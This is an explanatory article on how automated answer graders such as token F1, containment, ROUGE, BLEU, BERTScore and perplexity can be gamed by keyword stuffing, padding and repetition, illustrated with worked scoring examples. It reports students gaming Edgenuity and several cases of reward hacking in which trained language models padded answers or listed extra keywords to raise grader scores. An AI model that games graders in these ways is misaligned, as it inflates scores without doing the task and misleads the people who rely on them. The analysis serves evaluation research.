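# Keyword stuffing and repetition against automated answer grading, and why aggregate scores miss them

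## How automated graders score an answer

In automated answer grading, a computer program, rather than a person, scores written answers. Schools use it for short-answer questions, and developers of language models use it to measure and train their models. Correctness and usefulness are hard to compute, so the program computes a proxy, such as how many words the answer shares with a reference answer or how many expected facts it contains. A text can score well on the proxy and still be useless to a reader. One example is a bare list of technical terms. Another may be a phrase repeated forty times, depending on how the program counts. These practices are usually called keyword stuffing, padding and repetition.

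### Why programs do the grading

Automated graders are used mainly because human grading takes so much time and labour. According to *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, open-ended answers take so long to mark that many teachers set multiple-choice questions instead, even though composing an answer helps students learn. Machine translation researchers had a similar problem. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote that human evaluation of a translation system could take months, and that the labour could not be reused for the next version. They proposed a program to replace human judges whenever developers needed quick or frequent results. *SurveyEval* (2025) gives similar reasons for using graders built on large language models (LLMs): they scale, are consistent, and need little human annotation.

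People usually trust an automated grader because its scores correlate with human judgments. Papineni and colleagues tested their program on translations by three commercial systems and two people, and it ranked the five in the same order as human judges did. This is good evidence that the program can grade ordinary translations, but weaker evidence that it can grade text that a person or training process has shaped to score well, because none of the five was doing that.

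A grader receives the answer under test and, in most designs, a reference answer (a model answer, usually written by a person) or a list of criteria to judge it by, and returns a number. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a grading tool that the company is now retiring, sets the range at 0 to 1 and recommends partial credit over a bare pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s evaluation software, documented in UK AISI's *Scorers*, then combines the scores of individual answers into one figure for the whole test, such as their mean. OpenAI's tool can also use a formula to merge several grades of one answer, which has its own hazards.

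### Five kinds of grader

Word-overlap graders count the words or short phrases that an answer shares with the reference. The best known are BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries. A plain count doesn't match synonyms, so it can score an answer with a different meaning above a correct paraphrase. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

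Similarity and likelihood graders use numbers from a language model instead of counting identical words. BERTScore, the remedy Zhang and colleagues proposed, represents each word or word-piece as a vector that depends on its context. It pairs each vector with the closest one in the other text and averages the similarities. A likelihood grader uses the probability that a language model assigns to the answer's words, given the words before them and sometimes a source or reference text.

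Claim checkers split an answer into statements, look for evidence on each, and report the share that the evidence supports. In an example from *DeepFact* (2026), a checker assessed a sentence saying that exact-match and F1 scores are common for short answers but suit long ones less well. It split the sentence into those two claims, found published support for both, and returned the verdict "Supported". *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used a claim checker named VeriScore as one of nine measurements of long answers.

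Checklist graders compare an answer with a list of things it should contain and add up the items they find. The items may be nuggets, which are single short facts, or weighted criteria in a rubric written for one question. *ResearchQA* (2025) has an LLM rate how far an answer covers each rubric item, from 0 for not at all to 4 for completely. The LLM, gpt-4.1-mini, judged items completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human experts. Totals are typically weighted sums, which Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) criticize in *ExecRubrics* because a sum handles penalties and overriding conditions badly.

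LLM judges are large language models prompted to grade an answer directly. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes judges given no added guidance from those given a rubric, a reference, or both. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes some judges that score one answer at a time and others that choose between two. The judge's output is text, so a program has to turn it into a score. The default prompt in UK AISI's software asks the judge to write "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and a search pattern then extracts the letter. This method overlaps with checklist grading, where an LLM often ticks the items.

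### Counting overlap

Word overlap is the easiest of these to work through by hand, and its vocabulary recurs in most of the others. Take the question of why bread rises, with this reference answer:

> yeast ferments sugar and releases carbon dioxide which inflates dough

A token is a unit of text that a grader counts. Here each word is a token, so the reference has ten. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. The reference contains nine bigrams, which are runs of two tokens, such as "Yeast ferments".

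Let *m* be the number of tokens that the answer and the reference share, |*a*| the number of tokens in the answer, and |*r*| the number in the reference. Precision is the share of the answer that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer:

$$P = \frac{m}{|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|r|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would:

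$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|a|+|r|}$$

The same formulas work for bigrams or longer runs, with *n*-grams in place of single tokens throughout.

Two cruder measures return only 0 or 1. Exact match is 1 when the answer and the reference are identical strings. Containment is 1 when the reference string occurs anywhere in the answer, whatever surrounds it. context_bench's *AnswerQuality*, the documentation of an evaluation library, compares the measures on the reference "Paris" and the answer "The capital is Paris." Exact match is 0, while containment and recall are both 1. F1 is 0.5 because only one of the three tokens left after removing "the" matches the reference, so precision is one third.

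*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) brought exact match and token F1 into common use for question answering. Its dataset held more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer was a segment of the passage, often as short as "gravity" or "within a cloud". Both metrics ignore punctuation and articles. Token F1 compares the two texts as bags of tokens, so it depends on how many times each word appears but not on word order. A single "yeast" in the reference can match only one "yeast" in the answer, a limit known as clipping (*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025). If a question has several reference answers, the grader takes the highest F1 among them (*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, 2022). The formulas have hardly changed since, and *BOS Summary* (2026) applies them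 to a current benchmark.

Now compare two answers to the bread question. Answer A comes from someone who understands the process and uses everyday words:

> yeast eats sugar and gives off carbon dioxide gas that puffs up the dough

Answer B is a list of keywords:

> yeast sugar carbon dioxide dough ferments releases inflates

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the answer | 14 | 8 |
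| Tokens matching the reference | 6 | 8 |
| Recall | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Precision | 6/14 = 0.43 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Contains "carbon dioxide" | 1 | 1 |
| Bigram F1 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

B scores higher than A on recall, precision and, by a wide margin, F1, though it asserts nothing. A loses recall because it uses "eats", "gives off" and "puffs up" where the reference has "ferments", "releases" and "inflates", and it loses precision because of the small words that English needs to make a sentence. B loses points only for leaving out "and" and "which". These counts include articles, but dropping "the" from A, as Rajpurkar and colleagues would, raises its F1 to just 0.52.

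Containment doesn't separate the two answers either. Neither contains the full reference as a string, and both pass if the grader looks for the key phrase "carbon dioxide" instead. Bigram matching does score A higher, because B's words are out of order. But A has only one extra matching pair, "sugar and", which has little to do with bread.

### Stuffing, padding and repetition

Answer B is a case of keyword stuffing because it contains the expected words but not the statements that would answer the question. Padding is added text that contributes no correct, relevant information. It may contain none of the expected words, and it may be fluent and even true, like a paragraph on the history of baking attached to Answer A. Repetition is stating the same words or the same claim more than once without adding information. All three can produce an answer that is useless to a reader, which the following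 sections call a degenerate answer, but a sentence or two of padding around a sound explanation only makes it tedious to read.

Deleting the padding, repeats or keywords from an answer is a fairly good way to tell the three apart. A padded answer keeps whatever explanation it had, a repetitive answer keeps one copy of its claim, and a stuffed answer has nothing left that bears on the question. The three also affect different terms of the formulas. Stuffing raises *m*, the number of matches. Padding raises |*a*|, the length of the answer, and generally doesn't change *m*, so it lowers precision but not recall. Repeating a matching word always raises |*a*|, and also raises *m* if the grader counts every copy.

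Two more answers to the bread question isolate these effects. Answer C is "yeast ferments sugar" written four times, twelve words in all. The statement is true but incomplete as an explanation, and three quarters of the answer is repetition. Answer D is forty words long and scatters all ten words of the reference among thirty others. It also gives a wrong cause for the dough rising, so it is stuffed, padded and false.

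### Deliberate, trained and accidental cases

Some people write degenerate answers on purpose. In September 2020 a twelve-year-old in the United States got 50 out of 100 on a history assignment, seconds after submitting it to the online learning platform Edgenuity. His mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, studied the correct answers that the platform then revealed and guessed that it was scanning for keywords. From then on he wrote two long sentences followed by a disjointed list of relevant terms, and his mother reported full marks on every assignment, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020). This could work because Edgenuity graded keyword questions by containment, with a list of acceptable strings. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule from the company's website: zero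 if the response includes none of the keywords, 100 per cent if it includes at least one. Other students got perfect scores by pasting the question into the answer box, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. Teachers could review the grades, but students complained that they did not seem to.

Keyword stuffing can also arise without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training shifts the model towards outputs that scored well. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way to name the emotions of people in videos. The metric disregarded synonyms, so redundant words were not penalised, and each additional word was another chance to match the right label. The model drifted into long lists of overlapping emotion words. This is reward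 hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Length penalties fixed the overlong lists and lowered the benchmark score from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05, depending on the penalty. Training therefore produced the surplus words even though they seem to have added less than one point to the score.

*CoRe* (2026) describes a similar case in video search, where a model that rewrites queries learned to append clauses mentioning several things the user might have meant. The training relevance score had a mild bias towards word overlap, and the added clauses covered more keywords. The score also covered only the start of each query, up to a fixed cap, so anything the model wrote past the cap could not lower the score.

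Repetition can also be a malfunction. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When naming the 88 constellations, one of the smaller models got the first 47 mostly right, then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41, with the numbering intact. With the worst combination of model and prompt, seven of eight attempts ended in a loop.

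Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found loops in every open reasoning model they tested on competition mathematics when the next word was chosen with little randomness. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. By that test, a small Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a much larger one in 37%. One mechanism they propose is that a model loops when it cannot tell the right next step from other candidates. If the right step should have a probability of 0.7 and restating an earlier fact 0.3, a model that confuses the right step with four others gives each of the five 0.14, and restating the fact becomes the most likely choice. Each repetition then makes the next one more probable. Many of these loops occur in the model's working rather than its final answer, so they reach a grader that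 scores the whole response but not one that extracts only the last line.

Zhang and colleagues define an evaluation metric as a function of two texts, the reference and the candidate, so the score does not depend on why or how the candidate was produced. Answer B would get an F1 of 0.89 against the reference whether a student typed it to get through homework, a model arrived at it after thousands of rounds of training, or a model produced it through a generation fault. Claim checkers, checklists and LLM judges use more than word counts, but they too normally have only the text and any guidance supplied with it. The origin matters for preventing more such answers, because a school can change an assignment, and a developer can change a reward or repair a model.

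## Keyword stuffing and padding against recall scores

The formula for recall, R = m/|r|, does not include the length of the answer. The reference is fixed, so |r| is constant and a writer can change recall only through *m*, the number of matching tokens. Each added word either matches something in the reference and raises recall by 1/|r|, or matches nothing and leaves recall unchanged. It cannot undo an existing match, so adding text never lowers recall.

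If a writer thinks a word has probability *p* of being in the reference, including it raises expected recall by *p*/|r|. This is a gain however small *p* is, so a writer who cares only about recall should include every word that might be there. A whole dictionary would score close to 1. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the words are all different.

Answer D from the bread example comes close to this strategy. Its forty words include all ten from the reference, so its recall is 10/10 = 1.00, its precision is 10/40 = 0.25 and its F1 is 20/50 = 0.40. On recall alone, D beats the keyword list B (0.80) and the honest answer A (0.60), although D gives a false reason for the dough rising. Recall over facts has the same weakness. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) writes the usual rubric reward as a weighted recall and notes that a high-scoring response can contain substantial low-quality content.

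### Containment and keyword coverage

A containment check returns 1 if the reference string occurs anywhere in the answer, so adding text around the string can't lower the score. This is easy to exploit when the reference is a short name. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a student thinks Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth are equally likely. Guessing one city passes a quarter of the time, but writing "Sydney Melbourne Canberra Perth" always passes. The check also passes "Sydney, certainly not Canberra", even though that answer explicitly rejects the correct city.

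*R1-Searcher* (2025), which trained language models to use a search engine, gives some idea of how this affects real systems. It scored answers both by containment, which it called "cover exact match", and with an LLM judge. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several facts, the judge accepted more answers than containment did for nearly every system, as one would expect if it recognized paraphrases. The exceptions were IRCoT, a method that mixes searching with written-out reasoning, and two models built for step-by-step reasoning. On a second dataset, one version of IRCoT scored 0.492 by containment and 0.114 by the judge. A likely reason is that long reasoning names several candidates, and an answer passes containment if any one of them is right.

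Training can push a model towards such answers. When *R1-Searcher* used containment as the reward, the model often wrote long responses that included irrelevant information along with the correct answer. The effect on the final scores was modest. On HotpotQA, the model trained on containment scored 65.0 on containment, compared with 65.4 for a model trained on F1, but it scored 4.6 points lower on exact match. The other two datasets showed no consistent difference of this kind.

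*ZeroSearch* (2025), another search-training project, switched to an F1 reward after its model wrote excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one. The paper calls the original reward exact match, but a strict exact match would give these answers 0, so the reward presumably came closer to checking whether the response contained the correct answer.

Keyword-coverage scorers check for a list of words, whereas containment checks for one string. *Keyword coverage scorer*, a documentation page for the AI agent framework Mastra, describes one that takes its keywords from the user's input and needs no reference answer. It drops common words, ignores differences in capitalization and word form, and divides the number of keywords found in the response by the number in the input. This is recall with the question as the reference. For "Why does bread rise?", the keywords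 would be "bread" and "rise". Answer A uses neither word and scores 0. Repeating the question scores 1.0, much as pasting it into the answer box did for some Edgenuity students.

The scorer collects keywords into sets, so repeating "bread" does not raise the score, but it does not penalize any other text. Mastra links to separate scorers for completeness, content similarity and answer relevancy, which a developer could run alongside this one, but the sample code on the page runs only keyword coverage.

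### ROUGE and fixed-length summaries

The best-known recall measure is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading summaries. Its basic form counts the *n*-grams that a summary shares with a human-written one and divides by the number in the human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

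For about a decade the weakness of recall did little harm here, because summaries had a set length. As Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, recount, the DUC summarization contests fixed the length in words or bytes, and good practice was to cut longer summaries down before scoring them. If every summary has *L* tokens, then

$$R = \frac{m}{|r|} = \frac{L}{|r|}\cdot\frac{m}{L} = \frac{L}{|r|}\,P$$

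When a length limit makes all summaries the same length, recall is precision times a constant, so the two rank summaries identically for any one reference. A padding word takes the place of a word that might have matched. The limit doesn't prevent keyword stuffing, because if an entry may have ten words, the ten words most likely to match are still the best entry.

Neural summarizers, which spread from 2015, produced summaries of varying length. In 2016 Nallapati and colleagues proposed replacing ROUGE recall with ROUGE F1, arguing that F1 can penalize longer summaries. According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the field adopted F1 without further discussion.

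They tested that assumption on a standard collection of news articles, using four summarizers. One took the opening sentences of each article, another took random sentences, a third took the sentences most similar to the rest of the article, and the fourth was a neural model. They ran the first three at lengths from 50 to 300 words in steps of 20, and varied the neural model over a shorter range. Recall kept rising with length, even for the random sentences. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gently, and no summarizer scored higher past 100 words than it had at some shorter length. F1 therefore penalized length only in summaries longer than most systems of the time produced. The sixteen systems they went on to compare produced summaries averaging between 43 and 85 words, a range in which longer summaries usually scored higher. Over that range, the random summarizer gained about five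 ROUGE points from length alone.

Their remedy was to divide each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences with the same average length. A result of 1.33 means that a system beats random selection by 33%. This reversed some published comparisons:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random F1 at that length | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank, limit of 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
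| TextRank, limit of 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| Neural extracts, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| Neural extracts, uncompressed | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |

In both pairs, the longer version scores higher on F1 and the shorter one scores higher after normalization. Normalization has its own bias, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because short summaries can more easily beat a random baseline by a large factor. A preference for length is also not always a mistake. In their small human study, raters gave opening-sentence summaries an average of 4.13 out of 7 for informativeness at a limit of 50 words and 5.22 at 110, presumably in part because the longer summaries contained more information.

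The method also compares systems by their average scores over many articles, and wouldn't catch a single keyword list. Answer B has eight words and answer A has fourteen. A random eight-word text would match the reference less well than a random fourteen-word text, so dividing by the random score would widen B's lead.

### What F1 fixes and what it leaves

Under F1, the thirty surplus words move D from the lead to last place, with 0.40 against 0.50 for A. But the penalty is mild. An answer that contains the whole reference has an F1 of 2|r|/(|a|+|r|), which for a ten-word reference is still 0.50 when the answer is thirty words long. D would therefore tie with A if it had twenty surplus words, and win with nineteen.

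Under recall any word with a chance of matching is worth adding, and F1 only raises the bar. Adding a word that matches with probability *p* changes the expected F1 from 2*m*/(|*a*|+|*r*|) to 2(*m*+*p*)/(|*a*|+|*r*|+1), which is an improvement whenever

$$p > \frac{m}{|a|+|r|} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

So a writer whose answer scores 0.50 gains on average by adding any word with more than a one-in-four chance of being in the reference. If the answer scores lower, even less likely words are worth adding.

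The student choosing among four equally likely capitals still gets a higher average F1 by listing them all. A single guess scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. The list always has one match in four words, so its F1 is always 2/(4+1) = 0.40. The single guess is the better choice only under exact match.

The training experiments broadly agree with this. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared F1 and exact match as rewards for a model that answers questions by searching. Early in training, answers were about 18% longer on average under the F1 reward than under exact match. Training was also less stable under F1, and the resulting model scored lower on both F1 and exact match. In *R1-Searcher*, the F1-trained model had scored far higher than the one trained on exact match, so the better reward seems to depend on the set-up. *R1-Searcher* also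 reported longer responses under F1, but these included reasoning and searches as well as the answer.

A longer answer isn't necessarily a hedged one, so word count is a poor test for hedging. *SanSi* (2026) trained a model to answer short factual questions and used a grader to label answers "hedged" if they made several guesses. After training, 17.5% of answers contained the reference answer plus further words, up from 2.0%. A typical one was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for the reference "Dr. Socrates". The grader accepted 95.6% of these answers as correct and labeled 1.2% hedged. Another version of the training roughly doubled answer length and cut F1 from 39.5 to 29.1, but the share the grader judged correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. F1 penalized harmless extra words there, and the grader found hardly any rival guesses.

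F1 is worse than recall against keyword stuffing, at least in the bread example. B's lead over A grows from 0.20 on recall to 0.39 on F1, because a bare list has no extra words to lower its precision.

### Bigrams and word order

Counting bigrams puts the honest answer, A, ahead by 4/22 = 0.18 to 2/16 = 0.13, but only because A has one extra match, "sugar and".

Small edits to either text can reverse that lead without changing how well the answer explains bread. Moving "dough" to the end of B's list makes "inflates dough" a second match and raises B to 4/16 = 0.25, well above A, though B is still a list. Changing "and gives off" to "giving off" in A removes the match on "sugar and" and lowers A to 2/21 = 0.10, below B's original score.

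Matching longer runs of words doesn't separate A from B either. Neither shares a three-word run with the reference, so both score 0. ROUGE-L, which allows gaps, matches six words of A and five of B in the reference's order. But B is much shorter, so its F1 is higher, at 10/18 = 0.56 against 12/24 = 0.50 for A.

Bigram recall catches the kind of stuffing in D better than word recall does. If the author scatters the reference words so that no two of them stay together, bigram recall is 0 even though word recall is 1.00. An author can get around this by stuffing whole phrases. Like word recall, bigram recall also doesn't fall when more text follows.

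### Weighting the key phrases

Another way to improve word overlap is to make important words count for more. *KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) starts from a case where plain overlap fails badly. The question was how many steps a hypothesis test involves. The reference answer was four, and the answer being graded was seven, in nearly the same words. That answer scored 0.778 on BLEU-1, which measures single-word precision, but human raters gave it 0.063.

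Their method uses a classifier that reads a question together with an answer and estimates, for each word, how likely it is to belong to the short phrase that answers the question. The estimates become weights. Writing *k* for the weights of words in the answer and *k′* for those in the reference, precision and recall become

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{\text{matching}} k_i}{\sum_{\text{answer}} k_i}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\sum_{\text{matching}} k_i}{\sum_{\text{reference}} k'_j}$$

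With weighting, the "seven steps" answer's score fell to 0.057. On a set of questions with full-sentence answers, weighting raised ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings of correctness from 0.309 to 0.698. Lee and colleagues tested ordinary answers from trained models. They didn't test bare keyword lists, but the effect on those can be worked out from the formula.

Every word in B matches the reference, so the numerator and denominator of B's precision are equal and *P* is 1 whatever the weights. B loses recall only for omitting "and" and "which", and a weighting that favours key phrases gives those two words almost no weight. Suppose that content words weigh 1, function words such as "and" and "the" weigh 0.1, and the classifier treats D's thirty extra words as filler, also weighted 0.1.

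| | Answer A (honest) | Answer B (keyword list) | Answer D (stuffed, padded, false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Weighting barely helps A, which loses points on content words like "eats" and "puffs" that the reference expresses differently. It raises B to a nearly perfect score. D benefits most, because the surplus words that lowered its precision now carry very little weight. D's figure is generous, since its false claim about the cause would probably carry some weight.

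Changing the word weights wouldn't help A, as long as a shared word has the same weight in the answer and the reference. A has higher recall than B only if "and" weighs more than "ferments", "releases" and "inflates" combined. If only "carbon dioxide" has any weight, both answers score 1.

The method might resist a list in one way. The classifier was trained on sentences and assigns weights after processing the whole answer, so it could give every word in a jumble of nouns and verbs a low weight because nothing there looks like an answer. The numerator of recall would then shrink while the reference kept its full weight. The weighted version of BLEU-1 would still give B a perfect score, because it measures only precision. The classifier is also least dependable on questions like the one about bread. Lee and colleagues examined the 100 worst disagreements with human raters and found that 31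 came from questions asking for a description. They attributed 17 of those 31 to inappropriate weights.

### Token recall in a 2026 evaluation

Recall scores remain in use, usually beside other measures. In *CRISS*, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) evaluated an assistant that helps cancer registrars apply coding rules. Their containment measure is the fraction of reference tokens that a response recovers, "independently of precision", which makes it a graded version of the all-or-nothing check described above. They applied it to answers to 208 questions, along with ROUGE F1, two measures of similarity in meaning (one of them BERTScore), and two LLM judges. The judges scored six qualities and flagged specific faults, such as citing a rule that doesn't exist.

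Models that could run locally scored higher on containment than proprietary ones, 0.401 against 0.288. Their answers were also flagged for hallucination more often on easy questions (70% against 40%) and medium ones (63% against 36%). On hard questions the rates were close, at 70% for the local models and 77% for the proprietary ones.

Seth and colleagues attribute much of the local models' lead to the proprietary models' caution, so the higher score is not clear evidence of padding. The proprietary models qualified their answer or declined to commit in 23.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the local ones, and a refusal recovers few reference tokens. The flags are also doubtful, since a manual review found some on answers with no invented citation. Containment would still miss any invented rules, because they leave the count of recovered tokens unchanged. The companion measures partly share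 this weakness. Seth and colleagues list ROUGE, BERTScore and the LLM judges among those that may favour a fuller answer even when it contains unsupported information.

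## Repetition against word precision and language-model scores

Padding lowers precision, but a writer can keep precision perfect by repeating a word certain to match. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate translation that is just "the" written seven times. One of its two references is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the candidate appears in that reference, so plain precision is 7/7.

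Their remedy was clipping, which token F1 also uses. Each word in the answer is credited at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that uses it most. "The" occurs twice in the sentence about the cat, so clipped precision is 2/7.

### The parts of BLEU

BLEU applies clipping to runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length *n* it computes a precision, and it then combines the four:

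$$p_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams after clipping}}{n\text{-grams in the answer}}, \qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP is the brevity penalty. It is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and otherwise

$$\text{BP} = e^{\,1-|r|/|a|}$$

Dividing by the length of the answer penalizes padding, clipping penalizes repetition, and matching longer runs of words penalizes jumbled word order. In one example from the paper, a good translation shares 17 of its 18 words with the references and a poor one shares 8 of 14. The gap is much wider for bigrams, where the good translation shares 10 of 17 and the poor one shares 1 of 13.

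With the geometric mean, a text that matches no phrases scores zero however high its word precision, because a single zero makes the product zero. Papineni and colleagues chose the geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs of words get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the precision of single words.

The brevity penalty lowers the scores of answers that contain only a few safe words. In another of the paper's examples, the candidate "of the" has perfect precision on words and on its one bigram, but the closest reference has 16 words, so the penalty multiplies its score by e⁻⁷, or less than 0.001. BLEU normally computes the penalty over a whole test set, so that a short sentence doesn't lose most of its score by being a word or two under length.

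The seven copies of "the" would get a BLEU score of 0 even without clipping, because "the the" occurs in neither reference. Clipping matters more when an answer repeats a whole phrase.

### Scoring the repetitive answer

Answer C from the bread example, "yeast ferments sugar" written four times, does that. The table compares it with the honest answer A and the keyword list B.

| Measure | Answer A (honest) | Answer B (keyword list) | Answer C (repetitive) |
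|---|---|---|---|
| Word precision, unclipped | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Word precision, clipped | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| F1, clipped | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Bigram F1, clipped | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BLEU, runs of up to three words | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping works as intended on single words. It counts only three of C's twelve words as matches, which puts C well below A. On bigrams, C scores higher than A even after clipping, 4/20 = 0.20 to 4/22 = 0.18. Each answer has two matching bigrams, but C scores higher because it has eleven bigrams in total and A has thirteen. A fifth copy of the phrase would lower C's score to 4/23 = 0.17, below A's.

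Clipping removes the credit for surplus copies, but C still gets credit for the first copy, which repeats a phrase of the reference word for word. C's advantage over A grows when BLEU counts longer runs of words. Of the three, only C shares a three-word run with the reference, so only C scores above 0 when BLEU counts runs of up to three words. Without clipping, that score would have been 0.66 instead of 0.17.

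Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where a precision of zero is very rare. They warned that its scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgments. Graders that score one sentence at a time often use a smoothed version to avoid zeros.

### Repetition in other words

Clipping keeps a separate count for each word, so it can't detect when a writer repeats a point in different words. The BLEU paper gives an example of this while arguing against recall. The references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", and the candidate is "I always invariably perpetually do". All five words still count after clipping, because each occurs in at least one reference. Bigram precision is 2/4, so the clumsy word order does lower the BLEU score.

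Repetition is harder to catch when an answer restates a whole sentence in different words. Suppose the bread question has a second reference, "yeast eats sugar and gives off gas that puffs up the dough". An answer that repeats the first reference word for word has a clipped precision of 10/20 = 0.50. Writing out both references also gives the same explanation twice, but the precision is 18/22 = 0.82, because only the second "yeast", "sugar", "and" and "dough" lose credit.

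With a single reference, the reworded sentence matches fewer of its words and lowers the score more. But an equally long sentence of new, correct information would lower the score just as much if it used words that the reference doesn't. Graders that count claims instead of words have a similar problem when they credit the same claim twice.

### BERTScore has no clipping step

BERTScore, which compares vectors instead of exact words, can recognize a paraphrase, but it has no equivalent of clipping. Let *x* stand for the vectors of the reference's tokens and *y* for those of the answer's tokens, with cosine similarity between them. Zhang and colleagues define precision and recall as

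$$P = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j}\max_i\, \text{sim}(x_i, y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_j\, \text{sim}(x_i, y_j)$$

and combine them into an F1. This is greedy matching: any number of answer tokens can take the same reference token as their closest match, so a reference token is never used up.

If similarity is simplified to 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, the maximum for an answer word is 1 when the word occurs anywhere in the reference, and *P* becomes ordinary unclipped precision. Answer C then gets a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.46, compared with an F1 of 0.27 after clipping. Its F1 would be 0.46 whether it contained one copy of the phrase or forty.

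In this simplified case, a writer can raise an answer's scores by repeating the part that matches best. Adding "carbon dioxide" five times to the end of Answer A increases its precision from 0.43 to 0.67 and its F1 from 0.50 to 0.63.

The actual vectors depend on context. The fourth "yeast" in C follows "sugar", whereas the one in the reference begins a sentence, so the two vectors differ and their similarity is below 1. Extra copies also change the context of the words around them. This usually penalizes repetition somewhat, but the penalty comes from the language model that produces the vectors, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. To explain their weighting of rare words, Zhang and colleagues assume that a word is likely to occur only once in a sentence, which is reasonable for ordinary translations but false for C. Some other metrics use optimal matching based on "earth mover's distance",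 in which a matched word has less weight left for other matches.

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested how large the penalty is in practice in *DEMETR*. They took about 1,000 translations into English, repeated the last word so that it appeared two or four times in a row, and counted how often each metric scored the unaltered translation higher.

| Metric | Last word twice | Last word four times |
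|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| BERTScore | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| COMET, trained on human ratings | 99.1% | 100% |
| BARTScore, based on likelihood | 78.0% | 95.0% |

BERTScore did better than BLEU, even though it has no clipping. The test was mild, though. It added at most three surplus words by repeating the last word of a sentence, which isn't necessarily the one that matches best. Someone trying to raise a score would choose more carefully which word or phrase to repeat.

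Karpinska and colleagues also found that BERTScore and COMET were more sensitive to a repeated word than to an added word that changed the sentence's meaning. The researchers had classed the repetition as a minor error and the change in meaning as a critical one.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) used BERTScore to mark answers right or wrong, depending on whether the score reached a threshold. Under this kind of grading, a small deduction for repetition changes the result only if it lowers the score below the threshold.

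### Scores based on likelihood

Likelihood graders have a more serious problem with repetition. The simplest of them is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability *p* that it gives each of the *n* tokens in a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Because the formula averages over tokens, adding a token to the end of a text improves the score whenever

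$$p > \frac{1}{\text{perplexity}}$$

At a perplexity of 21.8, adding any token with a probability above 4.6% improves the score, so a writer can keep improving it by adding easily predicted tokens.

BARTScore is also an average of log-probabilities, but it comes from a model trained to turn one text into another. Its precision version measures how probable the answer is given the reference, and its recall version measures how probable the reference is given the answer. A third version averages the two, and a fourth measures how probable the answer is given the source text.

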